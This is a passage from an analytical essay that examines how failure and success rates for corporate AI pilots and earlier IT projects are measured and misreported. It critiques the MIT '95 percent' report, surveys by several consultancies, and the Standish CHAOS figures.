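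Werbach also said that the report's flaws don't mean most deployments succeed. He thought there were good reasons to ask whether returns justified the level of investment.

Raynovich quoted Werbach and went further, calling the report propaganda. Some of his objections don't hold up. He took a chart's score of zero for the energy industry to mean that AI had produced no gains there, but the chart rates how far AI has disrupted each industry, using signs such as new business models and shifts in market share. He also set the 95 percent against Futuriom's own collection of more than 130 case studies in which companies reported explicit gains, though he admitted that the collection consists of successes. Even if the true failure rate were 95 percent, 500 of every 10,000 large companies would succeed, which is more than enough to fill such a list.

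Wiblin also overstated his own reading of the data when he said that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". The quarter is a share of organisations, each of which may have tried several applications, and an organisation could be counted in that quarter for a lasting gain in productivity without any extra profit.

The authors have said little in reply to the criticism. Challapally spoke to Estrada before it began, for the story that launched the report. He told her that companies were often hesitant to share failure rates, which, if anything, would make the interviews too optimistic. As an example of success, he cited start-ups run by 19- and 20-year-olds whose revenue had gone from zero to $20 million in a year. Those companies sell AI tools, so their revenue isn't evidence about the firms that pilot them.

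MIT distanced itself from the report later in 2025. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, described it as preliminary work by individual researchers that had not been peer-reviewed. In December, MIT's head of media relations confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and said that, as far as the university knew, they had not submitted the report for peer review. No follow-up study or interview data appears to have been published, and Zava found nothing beyond the original document when it looked in September 2026.

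### How the headline took hold

The study's own summary has a sentence about 5 percent of pilots, so Estrada did not invent the idea that 95 percent fail. But her newsletter of 18 August 2025 introduced a new definition of success. She wrote that about 5 percent of pilot programmes "achieve rapid revenue acceleration", a test the study had never used. She also described the research as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Three days later her colleague Kahn repeated both sample sizes.

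Technology shares fell on the Tuesday. The Nasdaq index closed down 1.4 percent, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5 percent and the software company Palantir lost 9.4 percent, according to Fortune (2025), which suggested that the MIT report might have unsettled investors. A second Fortune article (2025) described the sell-off as apparently "sparked in part" by the report and possibly deepened by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that investors might be caught in a bubble.

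How much the report contributed is uncertain. Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking*, a market report on the following day's losses, cited a strategist at the bank UBS who considered the study one possible contributor. It added that the larger factor might be that prices had risen too far, too fast. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. Analysts can almost always find news to link to a bad day on the stock market, and nobody can know how stocks would have moved that Tuesday without the report.

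The link still made the number famous. The statistic came from MIT and seemed to have wiped billions off the value of AI companies, but few readers could check it. Werbach and Raynovich both found a request form instead of the document. So the press described the study largely from other press reports.

Kahn came closest to defending the report. He argued that its result was in line with earlier surveys that had not moved the stock market, such as one in which the consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach production. He also cited S&P Global's 42 percent, but applied it to pilots instead of companies. These surveys measured different things, so they agree less than they appear to. His stronger point was that the authors had blamed the way companies use AI, while investors had read the report as a judgment on the technology.

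The figure was soon used for things the study had not measured. On 28 August, Loosararian (2025), who runs a robotics company, applied it in *AI's dirty secret* to the roughly $250 billion that AI start-ups had raised from venture capitalists in a year. He wrote that "only 5% of those projects created measurable value", and argued that AI is little use without good data. Challapally and colleagues had studied organisations that buy or build AI for their own work, and estimated that these organisations spent $30 to 40 billion on it. They gave no figure for the share of start-ups that create value.

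A year later, articles were still repeating the statistic without giving its denominator. In July, *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered* (James, 2026) presented it to Space Daily readers as a finding about the habits of the people deploying AI. On 2 November 2026, *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeated it alongside 2026 surveys without mentioning that anyone had disputed it.

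### What the study supports

The difference between chatbots and task-specific tools is the best-supported finding in the report. If 21 of the 52 firms had successfully implemented a chatbot, the confidence interval would be about 28 to 54 percent, well above the 2 to 16 percent for task-specific tools. Even a small sample can show a difference that large. Some of the difference may come from how success was measured, since the report defined it only for task-specific tools and a firm might count a chatbot as implemented once it had paid for the licences. But it is easy to believe that in early 2025 many more firms were using ChatGPT than had a working task-specific tool.

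The interviews are also useful for learning what goes wrong and where AI saves money. Users complained that company tools made them supply the same background every time and repeated mistakes they had already corrected. The savings that firms described came mostly from spending less on outside services. Some saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing, and others spent 30 percent less on outside creative agencies. These are the best results in the sample and don't show what a typical firm can expect. They do suggest where to look for a return, but according to the report, companies were putting most of their AI budgets into sales and marketing instead.

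The 25 percent success rate among firms that ran pilots has a very wide interval and covers pilots from January 2024 to mid-2025. As Wiblin pointed out, those pilots used 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's. Pilots that began in 2026 could have a quite different success rate, and the report has no data on them.

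## How good are the surveys and forecasts of analyst firms and consultancies?

Analyst firms sell research to companies that buy or make technology. Most recent AI surveys by these firms and the big consultancies have between 400 and 3,500 respondents, so chance is a minor worry. The 95 percent figure, by comparison, comes from 52 organisations. Yet in one 2025 survey, 74 percent of respondents reported a positive return from generative AI, and in another, published a month earlier, 60 percent of companies got almost nothing from AI.

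### How many trials reach production?

S&P Global surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior staff online, in IT and other departments, in North America and Europe. It asked those whose organisations had AI in production or proof of concept what percentage of their proofs of concept "are abandoned before production". The average answer was 46 percent. The 42 percent figure appears to be the share of respondents who answered above 50 percent to the same question. A year earlier that share was 17 percent.

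The question sets no time period, so one respondent may have answered for the past quarter and another for everything since 2018. The average also gives every company the same weight. If one firm drops 1 of its 2 proofs of concept and another drops 10 of 100, the average is 30 percent, although the two firms dropped only 11 of 102. The true share of abandoned projects could therefore be well above or below 46 percent.

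The 42 percent describes trials from 2024 and earlier, but many people who quote it give a later date. S&P Global ran the survey between 21 October and 25 November 2024 and compared the answers with those from late 2023. It published the results on 13 January 2025 in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025). That June, *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported in Fortune that the share had jumped from 17 percent in 2024 to 42 percent "so far this year". The trade site CIO Dive also compared "this year" with 2024, and Sneider (2026) dated the survey to March 2025. These errors probably arose because S&P Global names each survey after the coming year, so the one from autumn 2024 is titled "Use Cases 2025".

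Anaconda, a data science software company, wrote that the average organisation abandoned 46 percent of its proofs of concept, "up from 17% in 2024". That comparison is mistaken because the 46 percent is a share of projects and the 17 percent is a share of companies.

A jump of 25 points is too large to blame on sampling error. S&P Global attributes it to haste. In late 2023, 47 percent of organisations expected to have generative AI in use a year later, and 60 percent did. Firms that try many things quickly will drop more of them, but they can also end up with more working systems. S&P Global also found that firms with above-average failure rates weighed fewer factors when choosing projects (4.2 on average, against 4.9) and were less likely to check whether they had the data. Weighing more factors and checking for data may well be good advice, but the same person answered both questions,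 and a manager fed up with failed projects may also describe more harshly how the firm chose them.

Hanselman and Johnston (2026) discussed a newer round of the survey in *Agentic AI Use Cases*, an S&P Global podcast from January. They said many initiatives were stuck in limited deployment, but that people saw most projects as delivering value. Only S&P Global's subscribers get the full data from this round. The older results circulate freely, partly because the chipmaker AMD paid for a licence to reprint Johnston's report.

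For its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte asked 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments had moved into production. A quarter of them said 40 percent or more. Deloitte then asked why "so many pilots fail to reach production", but the experiments not in production could include pilots that had started only two weeks before the survey.

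Fifty-four percent of Deloitte's respondents expected to reach the 40 percent mark within three to six months, and Deloitte took this to show that the path to value was "clear and achievable". Executives' predictions about AI deserve less trust than that. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but in the 2026 survey only 14 percent of those at firms using AI said it had contributed to a decline.

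A later edition, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, draws on a survey of 3,500 senior leaders. Its seven key findings leave out what became of the 54 percent. They include a rise in the share reporting revenue gains, from 20 percent "in January" to 28 percent, although Deloitte had collected the earlier answers the previous August and September.

Wing, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, published a more optimistic survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*. In it, 181 chief-level executives expected a median of 50 percent of their AI pilots to reach production. Wing contrasted this with the MIT study. One respondent answered "higher than [the] MIT study", so at least one had its 95 percent figure in mind.

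Wing's hopeful number and S&P Global's alarming one are almost equivalent, because if firms drop 46 percent of their proofs of concept, up to 54 percent survive. The surveys differ in that Wing asked about expectations and S&P Global about past projects, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think the results contradicted each other.

The expectations behind the 50 percent figure were also split. Among executives at companies with at least 10,000 employees, 41 percent expected between 10 and 30 percent of pilots to convert, and 38 percent expected 50 to 70 percent. One chief information officer expected 75 percent because the company was careful about what it piloted. Another was running 1,000 experiments and thought 10 percent "would be good", so a low conversion rate there would be consistent with the company's plan.

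The advisory firm ISG asked 400 large companies to assess their three best-funded AI pilots, more than 1,200 in all and not all of them generative AI (Bakker, 2025, *Everyone Has a Pilot and a Copilot*). The best-known result is 31 percent, which ISG has defined in two ways. Its press release *AI Use Cases Double Though Business Outcomes Lag Ambition* (2025) gives it as the share of companies with at least one of the three pilots in production. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Jones, 2025) gives it as the share of all the pilots that are in production.

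ISG's 31 percent has been described both as the share of companies with at least one use case in production and as the share of use cases in production. Both can be true only if every company with one use case in production had all three of its use cases there, which is hard to believe. If 31 percent of companies had at least one in production, the share of use cases could be as low as 10 percent. If 31 percent of use cases were in production, up to 93 percent of companies could have had at least one. Jones's version, the share of use cases, is more likely to be right, because Jones is one of the study's authors and the press release opens with the number of use cases. Either way, ISG reported that the figure had roughly doubled in a year. Bakker described the projects outside production as moving slowly, with some distance still to go, so the other 69 percent are not a failure rate.

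### How many projects meet expectations?

Reaching production doesn't mean a project did what its backers hoped. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in the first quarter of 2025, and they reported that only 25 percent of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return on investment over the last few years and 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Braun (2025) noted in Fortune that 85 percent of the executives still expected a positive return from scaled-up AI aimed at efficiency and cost savings.

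The chief executive of a large company is not in a good position to know what share of its AI projects met their targets, so the 25 percent is an average of impressions. A project can also miss its target and still pay for itself, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 75 percent lost money.

In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the IT teams that run a company's servers, networks and support desks. They reported that 28 percent of AI use cases in their area fully succeeded and met expectations for return, while 20 percent failed outright. The other 52 percent fell in between. A headline based on this survey could give a failure rate of 20 percent, or 72 percent if it counted everything short of full success.

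Gartner also reported that 57 percent of IT leaders had seen at least one failure and 77 percent at least one success. One would expect these figures if each leader had about four use cases. If four projects each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. So it is true that most IT leaders have had an AI project fail, but this is compatible with four out of five projects not failing.

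The 28 percent applies only to AI in IT operations, so a sales department or a hospital could have quite different results. Failures were most common in ambitious uses, such as systems that repair themselves. In managing IT support, where the products are more mature, 53 percent of leaders reported successes.

ISG's respondents said that one in four initiatives achieved the expected return on growth, but half achieved the expected gains in efficiency. The gap probably has as much to do with the targets as with the technology, because it's easier to set a realistic target for the time a task takes than for extra sales.

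Three surveys with different respondents put the share of projects that meet expectations for return at about a quarter. The surveys come closest to agreeing on this figure, and I would give it more weight than any single headline.

### How many companies earn a return?

McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, judged their company as a whole. Thirty-six percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP to correct for differences in response rates. Thirty-seven percent attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT to AI, about the same as in 2025, although the share whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38 to 44 percent.

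Only 6 percent of respondents counted as "high performers", meaning they attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and said their organisation had seen "significant" value from it. This is a demanding test, since a bank with annual EBIT of $10 billion would need to attribute at least $500 million of it to AI.

McKinsey's advice relies heavily on comparing about 100 high performers, 6 percent of its 1,719 respondents, with everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may explain their results, but each respondent reported both, and an enthusiast is likely to exaggerate both.

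*The Widening AI Value Gap* (Apotheker, Beauchene and colleagues, 2025), from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reported the bleakest result. It studied more than 1,250 firms and found that 5 percent were achieving AI value at scale, 35 percent were starting to see returns, and 60 percent were getting no material value "despite substantial investment". However, BCG's own chart classifies nearly a quarter of that last group (14 of the 60 percentage points) as "taking minimal or no AI action", which contradicts the claim that they had invested substantially.

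BCG's 5, 35 and 60 percent figures come from a maturity score on 41 dimensions, which it described as capabilities in areas such as strategy, technology and people. The score therefore largely measures how a company approaches AI, and a firm could earn good money from one narrow system and still score badly.

Apotheker and colleagues reported that the top 5 percent of companies had 1.6 times the EBIT margin of the bottom 60 percent and 3.6 times the three-year return to shareholders. The three years began in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Some of the top companies were probably already doing well and had more money to spend on AI.

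*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), a report for the Wharton business school, is based on a survey of 801 senior decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, did the research in June and July 2025. Seventy-four percent of respondents reported a positive return on generative AI, 9 percent a neutral one and 3 percent a negative one, and 12 percent thought it was too early to tell.

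Korst and Puntoni's question made it easy to report a positive return. They asked what the return had been "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", and their examples of a significantly positive return included "major operational improvements" as well as clear financial returns. A vice-president could therefore answer without seeing any accounts. About 93 percent of the sample measured the return in some way, most commonly by looking at employees' engagement and productivity, such as clicks or hours of use. Only 46 percent of those who measured it, or about 43 percent of all respondents, tracked profit or loss from generative AI. So at least 31 percent of the sample reported a positive return without tracking profit or loss.

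| Source and time of survey | Unit | Denominator | Definition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Company | Respondents whose firms had AI in production or proof of concept | Abandons most AI projects before production | 42% |
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Proof of concept, averaged by company | The same respondents | Abandoned before production | 46% |
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | Company | 3,235 leaders at firms already using AI | At least 40% of experiments are in production | 25% |
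| Wing VC, October 2025 | Pilot | Estimates by 181 chief-level executives | Expected to reach production | 50% (median) |
| Jones for ISG, 2025 | Use case | Three best-funded at each of 400 large firms | In production | 31% |
| IBM, early 2025 | Initiative | Estimates by 2,000 chief executives | Delivered the expected return | 25% |
| Gartner, late 2025 | Use case in IT operations | Reports by 782 infrastructure leaders | Fully succeeds and meets expected return | 28% |
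| Gartner, late 2025 | Use case in IT operations | The same leaders | Fails outright | 20% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondent | 1,719, weighted by GDP | AI contributed to EBIT | 37% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondent | The same people | At least 5% of EBIT and "significant" value | 6% |
| Apotheker and colleagues for BCG, 2025 | Company | 1,250 firms, some with almost no AI | No material value, grouped by maturity score | 60% |
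| Korst and Puntoni, June–July 2025 | Respondent | 801 decision-makers at large US firms | Positive return, from internal conversations | 74% |

### Why the answers differ

The same company can count as a failure in some of these surveys and a success in another, even if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose an insurer has tried ten AI projects. It dropped six, is still piloting one, and has three in production, one of which met its target. Because it abandoned most of its projects, it is among S&P Global's 42 percent. It has deployed 30 percent of its experiments, which is below Deloitte's threshold. Its profits haven't changed, so it is not among McKinsey's 37 percent. But its vice-president for claims has heard that the letter-drafting tool saves everyone time, and tells Korst and Puntoni that the return is positive.

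BCG's own surveys show how much wording and choice of respondent matter. A year after the 60 percent result, BCG surveyed 152 chief executives of companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and nearly nine in ten said they were seeing cost or revenue benefits from AI "in targeted areas". Companies may have improved in the meantime, but the later question also required much less of them, and the sample excluded smaller firms. Only 14 percent of these chief executives had clearly defined the expected effect on profit and loss for all their AI initiatives, which must make many of the benefits hard to check.

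Answers also vary with the respondent's seniority. In the Wharton survey, 81 percent of people at vice-president level or above reported a positive return, compared with 69 percent of managers and directors. The senior group was also more likely to call the return significantly positive (45 against 27 percent). Korst and Puntoni describe the middle managers as "more realistic", but the survey can't show who is right. Managers see whether staff use a tool, while executives see more of the company but may be biased towards spending they approved.

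Most of the 12-point gap arises because 16 percent of the managers thought it was too early to tell, twice the share among the executives. Among those who gave a verdict, 84 percent of managers and 88 percent of executives called the return positive. The two groups differ more over whether it is too early to judge, and over how good the results are, than over whether the return is positive.

When McKinsey asked people about their own work, they reported similar benefits from AI at every level of seniority. However, 47 percent of mid-level managers and individual contributors reported some AI-related strain, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers. A survey that asks only senior people will therefore understate how common that strain is.

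How a survey treats "don't know" can change its result even more than the choice of respondent. Korst and Puntoni offered a separate answer for people who thought it was too early to tell, so the same question gives three failure rates: 3 percent reported a loss, 12 percent reported a loss or no gain, and 26 percent did not report a gain. The 63 percent outside McKinsey's 37 percent would include a software engineer who doesn't know how AI affects the company's EBIT.

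The way a survey recruits respondents can bias its sample. Deloitte admitted only organisations that already had AI in daily use, so a firm that had tried AI and abandoned every project could not take part. Wing surveyed executives from its own network between 10 and 14 October 2025, around a conference it was hosting. All were chief officers, and people who attend an AI investor's event are probably keener on AI than their peers.

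Sponsors can also have a commercial interest in the findings. Wing invests in AI start-ups, and it called its results "encouraging for startup founders". Korst is a partner at GBK and the founder of an AI consultancy. Consultancies that sell help with AI benefit most from a finding that AI pays off for a small group of companies that do it properly, since they don't gain if AI seems useless or if every company seems to be managing fine. McKinsey's high performers are 6 percent of respondents and BCG's "future-built" companies are 5 percent, and both reports are largely about how to join them.

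I don't think this means that the firms distort their data. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of headline. In the BCG report, the share of companies getting little or no value fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in 2025. That is the largest improvement in the study, but the report's title is about a widening gap. IBM's release put the 25 percent figure below a quotation from the head of its consulting business, who said that organisations which keep innovating "will emerge stronger". Sponsorship also can't explain why BCG's two surveys gave such different results, since BCG paid for both.

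### Gartner's forecasts

Readers can check a survey against its method, but checking a forecast requires someone to count the actual outcomes. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would have dropped at least 30 percent of their generative AI projects after the proof-of-concept stage, because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear value.

The press release has no count of abandoned projects. In its only survey, which Gartner conducted in late 2023, 822 business leaders reported average gains of 15.8 percent in revenue, 15.2 percent in cost savings and 22.6 percent in productivity. If anything, those results point away from mass abandonment. Gartner's analysts talk to many companies, and the forecast may reflect what they heard, but outsiders can't tell, as with Gartner's 2018 forecast about erroneous outcomes.

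Gartner later raised the figure and presented it as a finding rather than a forecast. On an undated web page, Gartner "finds" that at least 50 percent of generative AI projects were abandoned after proof of concept "by the end of last year", presumably 2025. The page gives the same four reasons in the same order as the 2024 forecast. Gartner also says there that it analysed "hundreds of GenAI implementations", but the stated purpose was to identify the causes of abandonment, not to measure its rate. The page omits the sample size, how Gartner chose the projects, and how many were abandoned. Gartner may have given these details to paying clients. But if those projects came from clients who had asked for help with projects in trouble, the rate among them would be far higher than among projects in general.

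The phrase "at least" also makes Gartner's original forecast of 30 percent easy to satisfy. It would be correct whether the real figure was 31 percent or 90 percent. If the real figure was 50 percent, the forecast was correct as worded but 20 points too low as an estimate.

The closest outside evidence is S&P Global's average abandonment rate of 46 percent. It covers all AI, not just generative AI, and relies on respondents' estimates, but it makes both of Gartner's numbers plausible. It also makes the 2024 forecast less impressive. S&P Global collected its answers only three months after Gartner's press release, so abandonment may already have been above 30 percent when Gartner predicted that rate.

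Gartner forecast in June 2025 that over 40 percent of projects with AI agents will be cancelled by the end of 2027. Its January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees asked how much organisations had invested in agents, and nobody can work out a cancellation rate from that.

To confirm the forecast, a researcher would first need to decide what counts as an agent, and surveys in 2025 differed widely on this. In the Wharton survey, 58 percent of decision-makers said their organisations were using AI agents in some way. In BCG's, a third of the top 5 percent of companies used agents, along with 12 percent of the next 35 percent and almost none of the rest, or roughly 6 percent of companies overall. Whether a forecast about "agentic projects" proves right could therefore depend on which definition is used.

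The researcher would then need to list the projects that existed on a fixed date, such as the day of the forecast, and follow each one to 31 December 2027. Without the fixed date, thousands of projects started in late 2027 would join the denominator before anyone had time to cancel them, and the rate would fall. The researcher would also need a rule for projects that a firm merged, paused or replaced with a better product. Companies that stopped replying are probably more likely to have cancelled, so the researcher would have to keep contacting them.

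A fairly small sample could be enough to test Gartner's forecast. If the true rate were 50 percent, a random sample of 400 projects would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 55 percent, clearly above Gartner's threshold. If the true rate were 43 percent, the interval would be about 38 to 48 percent, which includes the threshold, so the sample would not show whether the forecast was right.

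Nobody seems to have announced a study like this, so the most likely evidence in early 2028 is another survey in which managers estimate their own cancellations. Even a well-measured rate of 45 percent would need a comparison to show anything about agents in particular, since S&P Global's respondents put the abandonment rate for ordinary AI proofs of concept at 46 percent in 2024.

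## What was wrong with the older surveys of IT project failure?

The obvious comparison for an AI project is an ordinary IT project, and most of the failure rates people quote for IT projects go back to the Standish Group, a research firm in Massachusetts. In 1994, Standish surveyed IT executives at American companies and public bodies. It received 365 responses covering 8,380 software applications and published the results in *CHAOS* (1995), which sorted projects into three categories.

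| Category | Standish's definition | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Finished on time and on budget, with all the features first specified | 16.2% |
| Challenged | Finished and in use, but over budget, late and with fewer features than specified | 52.7% |
| Impaired | Cancelled during development | 31.1% |

Under Standish's definitions, a project that finished on time and on budget but lacked one planned feature was neither successful nor challenged. Standish probably counted it as challenged, because 7.3 percent of its challenged projects had all their features, so a project evidently did not have to be late, over budget and missing features all at once to qualify. If one of these defects was enough, a payroll system that went live a week late was in the same category as one that cost four times its budget.

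Standish also estimated that American companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion in 1995 on software projects they would later cancel. It put total spending on application development at "more than $250 billion" and probably multiplied that by its 31.1 percent cancellation rate, which gives a little under $80 billion for $250 billion. That method works only if cancelled projects cost as much on average as finished ones.

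The figures spread widely. In 1999, advisers to the US President on information technology used them in a report. *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects* (Johnson and Mulder, 2016), co-written by Standish founder Jim Johnson, lists hearings in the Dutch parliament among more recent uses. A critic complained in *The Chaos Report* (Cutter Benchmark Review, 2001) that one software vendor after another gave the numbers as a key reason to buy its tools. People also added the two worse categories together. *Jim Johnson, Creator of the CHAOS Chronicles*, on the software news site InfoQ, gives a combined figure of 84 percent for projects that fail or are "significantly" challenged.

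Robert Glass, a software engineer and columnist, asked in 2005 whether numbers like these fit what practitioners saw at work. In 2006 he argued that the computing era could not have happened without many successful software projects. This is a better objection to the idea that most software is worthless than to the idea that most projects run late, since a bank can still use a late system for twenty years. His other complaint, which was harder to answer, was that several researchers had asked Standish how it collected its data because their own studies mostly disagreed with it, and Standish had turned them away.

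### Was the average overrun 189 percent or 89?

A cost overrun is the amount by which actual cost exceeds the estimate, as a share of the estimate. A project estimated at $1 million that ends up costing $1.89 million has an overrun of 89 percent, and its cost is 189 percent of the estimate. Standish used both expressions for the same measure. Early in its 1995 report, it wrote that 52.7 percent of projects "will cost 189% of their original estimates". On the next page, it reported an average "cost overrun" of 178 percent for large companies, 182 percent for medium ones and 214 percent for small ones.

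Jørgensen and Moløkken's 2006 paper *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns* examined how people had interpreted Standish's figure of 189 percent for software costs. It found that, of 50 sampled web documents citing the figure, half described a 189 percent overrun, and the other half described a cost of 189 percent of the estimate or an overrun of 89 percent. Standish's own press releases used the larger overrun.

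Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown of overruns by size and got close to 89 percent. The breakdown supports them in other ways too. In the text of *CHAOS*, "almost a third" of projects had cost overruns of 150 to 200 percent, but in the table below, 29.6 percent of responses are between 51 and 100 percent and only 10.2 percent are between 101 and 200. The two agree only if "150 to 200%" means the total cost as a share of the original estimate, which is an overrun of 50 to 100 percent. The same adjustment reconciles the figures for time overruns.

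An average overrun of 189 percent is also very hard to reconcile with the table. Even if every project in the lower bands had the largest overrun its band allowed, the 4.4 percent of responses in the top band, "over 400%", would need an average overrun of about 1,900 percent. Standish therefore almost certainly misread its own statistic.

Even 89 percent is high. Jørgensen and Moløkken found three other surveys from the period, all of which had been through scientific review:

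| Survey | Sample | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues, 1984 | 23 software organisations, US | 34% |
| Phan and colleagues, 1988 | 191 projects, US | 33% |
| Bergeron and St-Arnaud, 1992 | 89 projects, Canada | 33% |

These averages include successful projects, while Standish's average overrun of 89 percent leaves them out. That explains only a little of the gap, because 16 percent of Standish's projects were successful. Including them with no overrun would lower Standish's average to about 75 percent, which is still more than double what the other surveys found.

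Standish's later surveys reported overruns of 142 percent for 1996, 69 percent for 1998, 45 percent for 2000 and 43 percent for 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken did not believe that companies had learned to estimate so much better in so few years, and took the fall as a reason to doubt Standish's method. According to InfoQ, Johnson and his colleagues at Standish held back the 1996 survey to look for the cause when they found that the share of failed projects had risen from 31 to 40 percent in two years while overruns had dropped. The two changes could be connected, because companies that cancel their worst projects sooner have fewer huge overruns left to report. A change in who answered the survey could also explain both.

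The inflated number did some damage. Jørgensen and Moløkken described a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. Its reviewers wrote that this was not so bad because the industry average was 189 percent. A consultancy used the same comparison to place itself among the elite of software developers. The two researchers admitted that they too had cited the figure uncritically in their earlier work.

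### Who answered the questionnaire?

The most serious doubt about the 1994 survey is that Standish may have asked for failures. Jørgensen and Moløkken found a description of the sampling in a 2003 edition of the CHAOS research. According to that description, Standish had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". Executives who received that request would naturally write about their failed projects and leave out the ordinary ones.

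Glass discussed this discovery in 2006 and said that if it applied to the whole survey, a 70 percent failure rate among failure stories didn't mean much. He added that nobody outside Standish knew how much of the data came from that request.

Johnson denied it the same year in an interview with Hartmann, *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*, saying "We're not asking for 'failure' projects." He described the original study as a mass mailing, "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level it received". But a low response makes a sample less random. The people who fill in a long questionnaire about software projects are probably those with something to say about them, so they are overrepresented when most people ignore the mailing. Johnson also said that Standish paid respondents so that they would not use the survey to push their own views. Payment may help with that, but it doesn't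 make up for the executives who didn't respond.

In Standish's favour, the 1995 report gives a total of 3,682 applications under development at the 365 companies, of which 431, or 12 percent, were on time and on budget. That count covers whole portfolios, so at least part of the questionnaire was about ordinary projects too. But the applications were still unfinished, so the 12 percent shouldn't be read as a success rate for finished projects.

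Accounts of the method also conflict. Johnson told Hartmann that Standish's methodology had "always been public". But when Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how the firm had selected its projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. It did not answer their question about what cost overrun meant. Johnson had a reasonable motive for keeping the raw data private, since companies would not have reported failures if Standish might name them, but Standish could have described how it drew its sample without naming anyone in it.

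Jørgensen and Moløkken thought readers should doubt the 1994 figures until Standish disclosed its definitions and sampling, but they did not claim to have shown that the figures were wrong.

### Why padded estimates look like success

The criticism that matters most for later surveys comes from *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010), and it would apply even if Standish's sample had been perfect. Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects, worth hundreds of millions of euros in total. There were several forecasts per project because organisations revise their estimates as work goes on.

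Standish's categories compare a project's outcome with its first estimates of cost, time and features. Eveleens and Verhoef objected that the categories count only misses in one direction. A project passes the cost test whenever its forecast cost is at least as high as its actual cost, so a forecast three times the actual cost passes, while one 2 percent too low fails.

Two invented firms, each with six similar projects, illustrate the effect. Firm A forecasts as accurately as it can. Managers at Firm B have learned that going over budget gets them into trouble, so they ask for twice as much money. Amounts are in thousands of euros, and for now the example considers only cost.

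| Project | Firm A: forecast | Firm A: actual | Result | Firm B: forecast | Firm B: actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94 | Success | 200 | 80 | Success |
| 2 | 100 | 97 | Success | 200 | 95 | Success |
| 3 | 100 | 99 | Success | 200 | 110 | Success |
| 4 | 100 | 101 | Challenged | 200 | 130 | Success |
| 5 | 100 | 103 | Challenged | 200 | 150 | Success |
| 6 | 100 | 106 | Challenged | 200 | 195 | Success |
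| Total | 600 | 600 | 50% succeed | 1,200 | 760 | 100% succeed |

Firm A's forecasts are off by about 3 percent on average, and its total is exactly right. Firm B's forecasts are off by 37 percent, it spent 27 percent more for similar work, and it tied up €440,000 that could have paid for four more projects. Yet Firm B appears to succeed 100 percent of the time and Firm A only about 50 percent.

An unbiased cost forecast is too low about as often as it is too high, so an unbiased forecaster can expect to meet the budget about half the time at best. Standish's definition of success also required the project to be on time and to have every feature. If the three criteria were independent and each had an even chance of being met, only 12.5 percent of projects would succeed. They aren't independent, since a project in trouble tends to be both late and over budget, so a good forecaster's success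 rate would be somewhere between 12.5 and 50 percent.

Standish's 16.2 percent is inside that range, so an industry of honest and skilled forecasters could have had a success rate about as low as the one that shocked people in 1994. That probably wasn't the case, because the other surveys found average overruns of around 33 percent, which suggests that forecasts were too low. But the success rate alone isn't enough to tell good forecasting from bad, or either from bad management.

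Eveleens and Verhoef also concluded that managing by Standish's definitions makes a company's estimates worse, because the easiest way for a manager to raise the success rate is to pad the forecasts. They further concluded that an average over many companies is meaningless if each company's forecasts have a different and unknown bias. Pooling the two invented firms gives 9 successes out of 12, or 75 percent, which is true of neither. Eveleens and Verhoef found that the Standish figures did not reflect what had happened at all in the real organisations they studied. Their data came from a few organisations, so they could test the definitions but could not offer a better failure rate for the industry.

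In the interview with Hartmann, Johnson called padding "sandbagging" and said that Standish had to watch for it. His 2007 magazine article, *How to spot a failing project*, reported that by 2006, 35 percent of projects succeeded and 19 percent failed outright. *One more study, the same old facts* (2007), a blog post, picked out another passage from the article. Only 3 percent of projects with labour costs above $10 million succeeded, and Johnson suggested that these "succeeded because they overestimated their budget, not because they were managed properly". Eveleens and Verhoef published the same point three years later. Johnson did not extend it to small projects, 73 percent of which succeeded in his data, but their managers may also have padded their budgets.

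### How Standish changed its definitions

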